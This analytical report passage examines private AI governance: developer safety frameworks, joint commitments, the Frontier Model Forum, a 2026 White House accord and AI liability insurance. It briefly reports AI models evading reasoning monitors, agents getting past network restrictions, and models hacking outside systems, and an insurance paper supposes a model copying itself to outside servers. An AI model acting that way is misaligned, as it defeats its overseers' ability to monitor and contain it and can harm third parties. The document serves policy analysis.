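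Uncertainty about rivals has opposite effects under the two policies. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival is careless before weakening its own safeguards, so the safeguards stay if it cannot find out. Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its competitors are careful, and it admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell. Companies usually keep the details of their security and unreleased models private, so this difference in the burden of proof may matter more than the wording of the conditions.

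These clauses make it harder to rate private governance on a scale, because a planner cannot score one company's policy without knowing what the others are doing. One careless newcomer could weaken several policies without anybody breaking a rule. Conversely, a law that forced only the most careless developer to improve could restore voluntary duties at its competitors.

### The first "Critical" model

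If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had any such model.

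OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company "cannot rule out" a Critical rating for Astra, the first model to reach that point. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. The announcement came soon after the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra, when OpenAI was already tightening its security.

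OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, gives an idea of how much safety measures can delay development and add to computing needs. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity being monitored. OpenAI expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. The company was also rewriting its safety framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

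In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large training run on 28 August and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

The evidence for the Critical rating was strong but not uniform. In one test, OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used web browser without technical advice. It built a working attack in 29 hours on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, then took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited that result to avoid the Critical label, but it applied the label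 despite the delay and extra cost.

For the release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more cyberattack requests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and warned that the new monitors might interrupt legitimate work. The monitors read the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what that reasoning revealed. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

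Whether OpenAI complied with its framework depends on how one reads the instruction to halt. On a strict reading, OpenAI had to stop all work on Astra once a Critical rating looked likely, and could not resume until a Critical standard existed. But some Astra training continued in August under the new controls while the company was still working out and introducing its requirements. On a looser reading, the duty began only when OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, and by then it had defined and applied stricter requirements. The framework does not settle which reading is right, nor does it require OpenAI to publish the Critical standard before resuming work. Either way, OpenAI had expected to revise the framework in advance but did not.

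The final judgement was also hard to check. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the same phrase its framework uses for High models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". Astra's release supports this objection to some extent. The framework led OpenAI to test, spend money and slow down, but it gave outsiders no standard for showing that the model was not ready.

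It is also hard to tell how much of the delay the framework caused. The Hugging Face breach would have embarrassed OpenAI into tightening security even without a written policy, and some of the training pauses were a direct response to the breach. The framework's contribution is clearest in the decisions about Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, so at least some of the stricter practice had outlasted the release.

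### How strong the policies are

The policies place fairly strong but uneven obligations on developers. OpenAI must test for named abilities and withhold a model it rates High until it judges the safeguards sufficient. Anthropic must report, explain and sometimes submit to review, but it now has to stop only in circumstances that may never arise.

Coverage is weaker because each policy binds only the company that wrote it, and a new developer does not have to adopt one. The policies do cover some unreleased models, which matters because the Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing. Anthropic's risk reports include internal models that could pose significant additional risks, and OpenAI's Critical safeguards apply during development.

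The developers do most of the verification themselves. SecureBio and Irregular could measure Astra's capabilities, but OpenAI decided whether the model's safeguards were good enough. Anthropic also commissions a review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers only whether it followed its procedures. A reviewer could confirm that the company published every report on time without assessing whether its models were safe. Staff can act as another check, since Anthropic lets them report suspected breaches anonymously and promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

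The policies are weakest on the consequences of a breach, as a dispute over an earlier OpenAI model shows. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against deception and sabotage of safety work that its framework required for a model with High cyber capability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act on its own over long periods, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the framework, OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk but not in the matching list of required safeguards, which gives the Midas Project's reading some support. The framework has no independent body to decide such a dispute and sets no penalty if OpenAI loses. Companies therefore interpret their own policies unless a law makes them enforceable,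 as a few now do.

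## Joint commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic and OpenAI both make some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. Companies can try to agree on safeguards in advance through a joint commitment, in which several developers promise the same safeguard so that none loses business by keeping it. AI companies have made such commitments since 2023, usually at a government's invitation. Some of the largest also run the Frontier Model Forum, an association for safety work.

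### Why companies promise together

Suppose two developers each expect to earn $100 million from a new model, and three months of safety testing would cost each $20 million. If only one tests, the other releases first and takes $50 million of its business. Each untested model also risks an accident that would damage trust in both companies, at an average cost of $30 million to each.

If both developers test, each earns $80 million, and if neither does, each earns $40 million. If only one tests, it earns nothing and the other earns $120 million. Each developer therefore earns $40 million more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. Economists call this free riding, because a developer that skips the tests benefits from the other's caution without paying for its own. A joint promise to test would make both richer, but it will hold only if breaking it costs a developer more than $40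 million. If outsiders catch half of all breaches, the penalty for each one they catch has to exceed $80 million.

Real companies have some reasons to behave better than this, since they deal with one another for years and some customers will pay for safety. Some kinds of cooperation also need no penalty to enforce them. For example, a warning about a new way to get around a model's refusals takes little effort to send and helps everyone who receives it.

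Agreements among many companies also tend to be weak, because a rule that every developer will sign can only be as strict as the least careful one will accept. The more careful developers could sign a stricter rule among themselves, but it would not bind the developer most likely to cause harm.

Competition law is a further obstacle because it generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they sell, and an agreement to hold back a dangerous model can look like a violation. A court might accept safety as a justification, but companies cannot be sure of that beforehand. Even exchanging warnings raises legal questions. In June 2026, Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, asked a congressional subcommittee for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Regulators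 have reason to be wary, since companies could also use safety meetings to keep out competitors.

Companies outside an agreement can weaken the safeguards of those inside it. Meserole described how a developer can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, to copy the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. If the developer then releases the copy openly, anyone can misuse it. The Forum's members have a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying their models, but the safety problem exists regardless.

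### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum still had the same six members in June 2026. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it is a non-profit that is funded by members' fees, does no lobbying and has a board of members' representatives. It works mainly on severe risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or carry out advanced cyberattacks. By June 2026 it had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations.

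All the members at the time signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after the Forum had spent a year working out its scope and legal protections with their experts and lawyers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three kinds of information that members may exchange:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards
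- threats, such as the identity and methods of people trying to break into or manipulate models
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or the ability to act without human direction.

Sharing is voluntary, and none of these categories covers release dates or plans to slow down. Those are the topics on which competing developers most need reassurance and competition law is most likely to cause problems. The agreement therefore covers the easy kind of cooperation, where each company benefits from the information the others share.

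In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used the agreement to develop guidance on requests that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. The Forum planned a trial of sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It gave no figures on each member's contributions, so outsiders cannot tell whether some mostly receive information.

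The Forum's other work in 2026 was largely advice. In February it added a report on managing advanced cyber risks to the series of technical reports on frontier safety policies it had begun in April 2025. In May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) published a brief on how developers might voluntarily warn governments about new capabilities, and called for clearer legal protection for those who share such information. In June it published another brief, on the security of AI agents, covering the model, the software around it, its environment and the tools it can use. Meserole told Congress that in high-risk uses, no single agent should be able to read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world.

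Good advice from an association does not ensure that its members follow it. When the brief on agents came out, OpenAI's own agents were getting past network restrictions in internal tests, and OpenAI did not understand what had happened until weeks later.

The Frontier Model Forum has little power over a member that breaks its commitments. The Forum's *Membership* sets demanding conditions for joining. A company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose serious risks, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, and support outside research. It must also show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and help pay for the Forum's work for at least three years. But the criteria set no penalty for a member that later falls short, and the decision to punish one would presumably be made by a board representing that member and its competitors.

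Two events early in 2026 might have tested the Forum. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, and a watchdog accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its policy required. Both companies were still members in June. Neither had clearly broken the membership criteria, which say that a review "may lead" to a delay but don't require a delay. By contrast, ABTA, the British travel association, can fine or expel members.

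### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

The best measurement of how well AI companies keep joint promises covers the commitments they made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues. One was to set up or join a forum for sharing safety standards, and four of the first seven signatories founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023.

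Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for this, which required company documents to identify such a team and indicate that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

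With some help from an AI search tool, the researchers searched documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the White House had written the commitments without saying what would count as keeping them.

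The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. Average scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Report models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them | 35% |
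| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The top score overstates the industry's performance. Half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, so they had nothing to label but received the points anyway. Labelling accounts for four of the 30 indicators, so this added 13 percentage points to each of their scores. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 per cent, which is still the best result in the study.

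The lowest average score is either 17 or 23 per cent, because the paper scores Palantir, a data analysis company, inconsistently. The summary lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points for protecting model weights, which gives the lower average, but the detailed results give it full marks. Either way, at least ten companies published nothing that earned a point. A low score is less alarming here than elsewhere, because describing security in detail may help a thief. But for each of the three indicators, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

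A company may have kept more of its commitments than public evidence shows. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing any evidence. Wang and colleagues gave only OpenAI and Anthropic points for sharing non-public information with the government. Both companies had announced agreements giving a federal institute access to their models. Others may have shared information without announcing it.

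The researchers gave a company credit for any adequate step in the right direction, even if it did something contradictory elsewhere, which can make the company look better. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

A high score guarantees little about a company's safety practices, as OpenAI's later record shows. One of the five points it missed was for empowering its trust and safety teams. In September 2026, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The study measured what companies had published about their safety work,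 which rarely includes internal warnings of this kind.

Some of the practices have improved since the study's cut-off date. The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement three months later. According to Meserole, many frontier developers had voluntary channels for sharing information with the US government by June 2026; the study had found two that did. The 2023 commitments remained in place after the government rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

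### Does membership improve conduct?

The Forum's six members had the six highest scores. They averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies, a difference of about ten of the 30 indicators. The lowest-scoring members, Amazon and Meta, were well ahead of IBM, the highest-scoring non-member.

Membership could have caused some of this. Wang and colleagues note that the Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. Staff who meet their counterparts at other companies may also learn good practices and find it easier to argue for them within their own companies. One of the ten points follows almost automatically from membership, because it is given for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Seven companies earned that point, most of them through the Frontier Model Forum.

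Selection probably explains more. A company had to support outside research and publish its guidelines on risk before it could join, and the study scored companies on much the same things. Amazon and Meta had been members for only seven months when the study's evidence ended, a short time to transform a large company. They scored 67 per cent each, while the four founders averaged 78 per cent. That difference could mean longer membership helps, or that the most committed companies founded the Forum.

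The effect of signing early is hard to separate from the effect of membership. The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments were the six that founded or later joined the Forum, and Inflection, which never joined. Inflection scored 37 per cent, less than half the founders' average. This suggests that signing early does not by itself explain the high scores, but one company is too little evidence to be sure.

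Wealth also helps, because testing models and writing reports takes staff. It cannot be the whole explanation, since Apple and Nvidia are both rich, yet Apple came last and Nvidia scored 50 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

Scores from before and after each company joined would better separate these explanations. The study has only one score for each company, so it cannot show what membership changed. It also cannot show what the White House commitments changed, since some companies might have tested their models and published the results even if they hadn't promised to. Until someone makes the before-and-after comparison, a planner can reasonably treat Forum membership as a sign that a developer already takes safety fairly seriously, but as much weaker evidence that a careless developer would improve by joining.

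### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul summit of May 2024 brought in companies from more countries. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Wang and colleagues group the eight commitments under three aims: better risk management, accountability and openness to outsiders. Each company promised to publish a frontier safety policy before the next summit, in France, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below thresholds set in advance.

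The companies did better at publishing policies than at binding themselves to stop. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a policy in 2025, which suggests that the practice spread. The count is an imperfect measure of compliance because it could include companies that had not signed in Seoul and would omit signatories that left an older policy unchanged.

The promise to stop has weakened. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed it in Seoul, but both now make exceptions that depend on what their rivals do. A company should need such exceptions less when its rivals have made the same promise, so the exceptions suggest that neither company trusted the promise to restrain the others. Such distrust would have been reasonable, because the promise carried no penalty and nobody was responsible for checking compliance.

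### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The text is about a page long, with a second page for signatures. It states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

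*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the Accord calls for. The Accord's original text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those dates.

| Layer | What each company should have | Deadline |
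|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and protection against unintended hacking | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Staff who check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
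| Board oversight | A committee of independent directors that receives reports from the teams and auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord imposes no penalties or new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start".

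The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments in some ways. Those listed many worthy aims, such as fighting climate change and educating workers, whereas the Accord focuses on whether a company's safety controls work. It also calls for independent auditors, and someone can check on any given day whether a company has hired one.

The deadlines are less demanding than they look. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The companies promised only to aim for the date of the board meeting. Only one of the five steps with deadlines, the roadmap, has to be public. Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies publish a report on how they had kept each commitment, but the commitments still don't require this.

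The Accord would also give auditors limited powers. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board committee, and the committee should see that the company fixes the problems. An auditor who found serious failures could not stop a release. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so it would have no external threshold to meet.

The Accord fits the prediction that an agreement among many companies will commit them to little. According to Deutscher, the signatories had already put several of its measures into practice. But it may still change the behaviour of the less advanced signatories. Two of the signatories, Nvidia and xAI, do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and the Accord adds something new for any company without an outside auditor or an independent safety committee. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign the Accord. Anthropic,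 Google, Meta and OpenAI are in both groups.

### A stricter club with fewer members

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are also planning a body that could do more than the Forum. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed it as a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, which oversees American brokers. OpenAI confirmed the joint work in September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies provisionally call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027.

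The authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify auditors, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, which drew on a report by the technology publication The Information (李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The authority would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, which could remedy the vagueness that made the 2023 commitments hard to score. The founders had not decided whether it would test models itself.

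*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that the authority's enforcement powers also remained undecided. The comparison with FINRA is weakest here. FINRA can fine and expel brokers, and expulsion matters because American law requires most brokerage firms to belong. The three companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but the White House's draft order did not win enough support within the administration. Without a law requiring membership, an AI developer could leave the authority and keep selling its models.

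Meta and many developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would probably be exempt from the first round of assessments, though a sufficiently capable model could make them subject to assessment later. A small group of similar companies can agree on stricter rules, so the founders may have been right to start with three. But the founders would also decide which models count as frontier models, and critics told The Information that the authority could become a barrier to competitors, especially those with open models. Requiring expensive audits could make everyone safer and still favor the companies that can most easily afford them.

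### Restraint outside the clubs

Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum and did not sign the commitments made in Seoul in May 2024 or at the White House. Yet it limited one model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent.

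The method suits an open-weight developer. OpenAI can block a dangerous reply or suspend a customer because its models run on computers it controls. Moonshot loses that control once someone downloads the weights, and a determined user can remove a model's trained refusals. Adding knowledge that the model never acquired is harder, although a user with suitable data and enough computing power could teach it some of that knowledge through further training.

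The restraint was real but small, since Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the new model's improvement in hacking. The previous model had scored 33 per cent. The new one scored 48 points higher, and would have scored 57.5 points higher without the change. The released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Outsiders can test the published model, but they have to rely on Moonshot for the score it would have had without the change.

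Even so, Moonshot accepted a weaker result on a test that developers use to compare their models, without a promise from its competitors to do the same. It may have wanted to reassure foreign customers or the Chinese authorities, or its staff may have thought the risk too great. A planner who measured private governance by membership in industry safety groups would miss this decision and give Moonshot the same score as a non-member that had removed nothing.

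## Pressure from insurers, investors, customers and staff

Developers' promises to one another are weak mainly because breaking them has few consequences. Insurers, investors, customers and staff can penalize carelessness without waiting for rival developers to agree. Insurers can raise premiums, investors can withhold money, customers can buy elsewhere, and researchers can resign. All of them rely to some extent on the state, which decides who is liable for harm, what companies must disclose and which contracts courts will enforce.

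### How a premium can pay for a safeguard

Insurance against harm to others depends on liability. If a court can order a developer to pay for harm its model causes, an insurer can take on that possible loss in return for a premium based on how likely the loss is and how large it would be. The insurer can also set conditions and check that the developer meets them, as in the furniture warehouse example. It excludes losses it cannot price.

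Suppose a developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of an accident that would cost it $500 million in damages. The expected loss is $10 million a year, and an insurer that adds a fifth for its costs and profit charges $12 million. A safeguard that costs $4 million a year would halve the chance of an accident. If the insurer can verify the safeguard, it charges $6 million. The developer buys the safeguard because it saves $6 million a year on the premium by spending $4 million.

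If the insurer cannot check for the safeguard, the premium stays at $12 million whatever the developer does, so the developer has no financial reason to spend $4 million on it. This is moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else will pay for an accident. Without insurance, a developer with enough money would buy the safeguard because it saves $5 million a year in expected damages. Insurance therefore weakens one reason to be careful, and it makes developers more careful overall only if the insurer's inspections and pricing more than make up for that.

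Insurance discounts can encourage a developer to buy a safeguard when it underestimates its own risk. Founders who put the chance of an accident at 0.5 per cent would expect the safeguard to save only $1.25 million a year, and would not buy it. A $6 million discount on their premium would give them a stronger reason to do so. But the same founders would expect only $2.5 million a year in losses and would think $12 million far too much for a policy, so they would probably buy one only if a customer or a law required it.

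The discount also fails to motivate the developer if it is judgment-proof, the economists' term for a company too poor to pay for the harm it causes. A developer with $100 million in assets can lose no more than that, so it has no reason to insure for more. The safeguard would cut the price of a $100 million policy from $2.4 million to $1.2 million, but that saving does not justify the safeguard's $4 million cost.

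Very large harms create the same problem for rich companies. Suppose an accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year would do $500 billion of harm, and a safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve that chance. On average, the safeguard would prevent $250 million of harm a year. If insurers will cover only $20 billion, the safeguard would lower the developer's annual premium by $12 million. If the developer has another $100 billion of its own to lose, the safeguard would also reduce its expected losses by $50 million a year. The total saving of $62 million is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer does without it.

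### When insurers reduce harm

The $20 billion limit comes from *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, in which Cristian Trout estimates the most that commercial insurers will cover for a single company. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer that did not fund the research but could gain business from the paper's recommendations.

By Trout's definition, insurance has a "net regulatory effect" if, despite the moral hazard it creates, companies take closer to the efficient amount of care than they would under market pressure, liability and self-interest alone. Care is efficient when another dollar spent on precautions would prevent exactly a dollar of harm. An insurer therefore has this effect when it persuades overconfident founders to buy a safeguard, but not when it requires one that the developer would have bought without insurance.

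For insurance to make companies more careful, two conditions have to hold. First, something must already be making them too careless, such as a lack of assets, competition, overconfidence or the hope of a government rescue. Short management tenures can also do this, because a manager who will leave in three years has little reason to prepare for a rare accident. A premium brings part of that accident's cost into this year's accounts. Second, the insurer must be able to change what its customers do, which depends on the kind of risk, customer and insurer, and on the structure of the insurance market. For example, an insurer that fears losing business to a laxer rival may stop asking difficult questions.

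Insurers have a mixed record of making other industries safer. Car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. Three insurers with 80 per cent of the market could organise this far more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers could. Trout also cites studies of environmental accidents, which found that companies with few assets took less care and that compulsory insurance could help. In nuclear power, the US government made insurance compulsory, but insurers and plant operators insisted that the government share the largest losses. In other cases, insurers have underpriced policies to win customers, or have encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information.

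Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI, and a discouraging one. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means of verification that would have let insurers push clients to reduce their risk as well as price it. In terms of the earlier example, cyber insurers learned to charge $12 million but couldn't tell which clients should pay $6 million. CSIS wants the federal government to build a database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's reporting system, to give insurers data to learn from.

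For frontier AI, Trout thinks insurers could help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the developer's customers. One of the paper's examples is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The Hugging Face breach of 2026 was a milder accident of the same kind. Trout expects insurers to help less where the victims are customers, because customers can demand a safer product themselves.

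Trout concludes that insurers will not achieve much of this unless a government intervenes. Trout recommends a law requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialist insurer that they own together. That insurer would have no rival to undercut it. The law would also stop a developer from relying on a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Trout thinks a broader law that also covered routine accidents would work less well.

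An insurer owned by the developers would have some of the Frontier Model Forum's weakness, since its members would be judging one another. But they would have a better reason to be strict, because each would help pay for the others' accidents.

### AI exclusions in 2026

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many losses involving AI because they did not exclude them. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Twenty years ago, insurers similarly discovered that they were covering hacking losses they had never priced. They responded by adding exclusions and selling separate cyber policies. AI could also cause many identical claims at once. In Lyons's example, a badly calibrated inspection system on a production line passes thousands of defective products before anyone notices.

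The Insurance Services Office drafts the standard wording that most American insurers use for general liability policies. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) lists three.

| Form | What the insurer no longer covers if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
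| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in policies for products and completed work |

The broadest form, which could exclude many claims, defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content such as text, images or code. If a mechanic followed a chatbot's faulty instructions and a car later crashed, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of AI. Judges will have to decide what counts as arising out of AI, and Trout notes that courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour.

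Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers were filing with state regulators to use the forms, but that their actual use would become clear only as policies came up for renewal. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, September 2026) described a divided market with no clear standard. Some British insurers have started to state explicitly that they cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions.

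Erin Kenneally warns that insurers are removing AI cover from policies faster than they are adding it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Kenneally's company sells evidence for pricing AI risks, so it benefits if insurers want to fill the gap in cover. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, also objects to sweeping exclusions, which he said could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

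When an insurer excludes AI accidents from a policy, the company must pay for them itself, which can make it more careful. But the insurer might otherwise have inspected the company's safeguards and charged a lower premium for good ones. If the company cannot pay, the victims bear the loss. Most affected policyholders are businesses that use AI, and few of them can make a frontier model safer. They can, however, ask the developer to cover their losses, which would shift some of the pressure to the company that can make the model safer.

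### How frontier developers cover their own losses

In 2025, Trout thought that developers' existing insurance policies probably covered most small accidents. They offered less protection against catastrophes, because policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and limit the payment for any single claim.

Copyright claims have already exceeded what insurers will pay. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors, and Semafor reported in October 2025 that the company would pay part of it from its own funds. Anthropic's IPO filing later disclosed that insurance had not covered the full amount (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money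 for claims and had discussed creating a captive, an insurer that it would own.

A developer that pays its own claims still has a reason to be careful because it would lose its own money. But no outsider prices its risks or inspects its safeguards. A captive insurer holds the money in a separate company, but nobody independent is responsible for it.

Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity or expertise of the entire insurance industry, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company also doubts its own insurance would be enough.

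Anthropic can now pay much larger claims without insurance. Trout thought in 2025 that a sudden $20 billion liability would probably bankrupt most AI start-ups, with Anthropic a possible exception, while Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the company's funds at $131 billion. Anthropic then expected to net about $117 billion by going public, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Liability alone should therefore give Anthropic a strong reason to avoid a $20 billion accident. Anthropic would most need an insurer for losses too large to pay itself, but an insurer could not pay those either.

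### Asking insurers to price imaginary disasters

Insurers avoid covering AI catastrophes partly because they have no past losses to learn from. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) proposed a remedy based on American terrorism insurance, which faced the same problem after the attacks of September 2001. A 2002 law requires certain insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and pay claims up to a deductible. If an attack causes extreme damage, the federal government pays most of the rest and may later recover much of the money through a surcharge on premiums.

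Carpenter and colleagues want to copy an annual exercise called a data call, which the US Treasury began in 2016. The Treasury's insurance office publishes a detailed account of an imaginary attack. Insurers estimate the losses and work out how much they and the government would each pay. An outside organisation combines their answers and sends anonymous totals to the Treasury. The exercise has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90 per cent respond.

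In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. Insurers are given the exact crash location and told to assume that cloud services return within a week. In another modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion. An AI version might involve a cyberattack by an AI agent or the release of a biological weapon designed with a model's help.

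Carpenter and colleagues argue that even rough estimates would be useful, because writing and costing scenarios would reveal weaknesses that governments and companies could fix. The terrorism programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year. Lloyd's of London runs similar exercises, which are voluntary, but only 57 firms took part in 2023, whereas more than 700 may have answered the Treasury's call in 2017.

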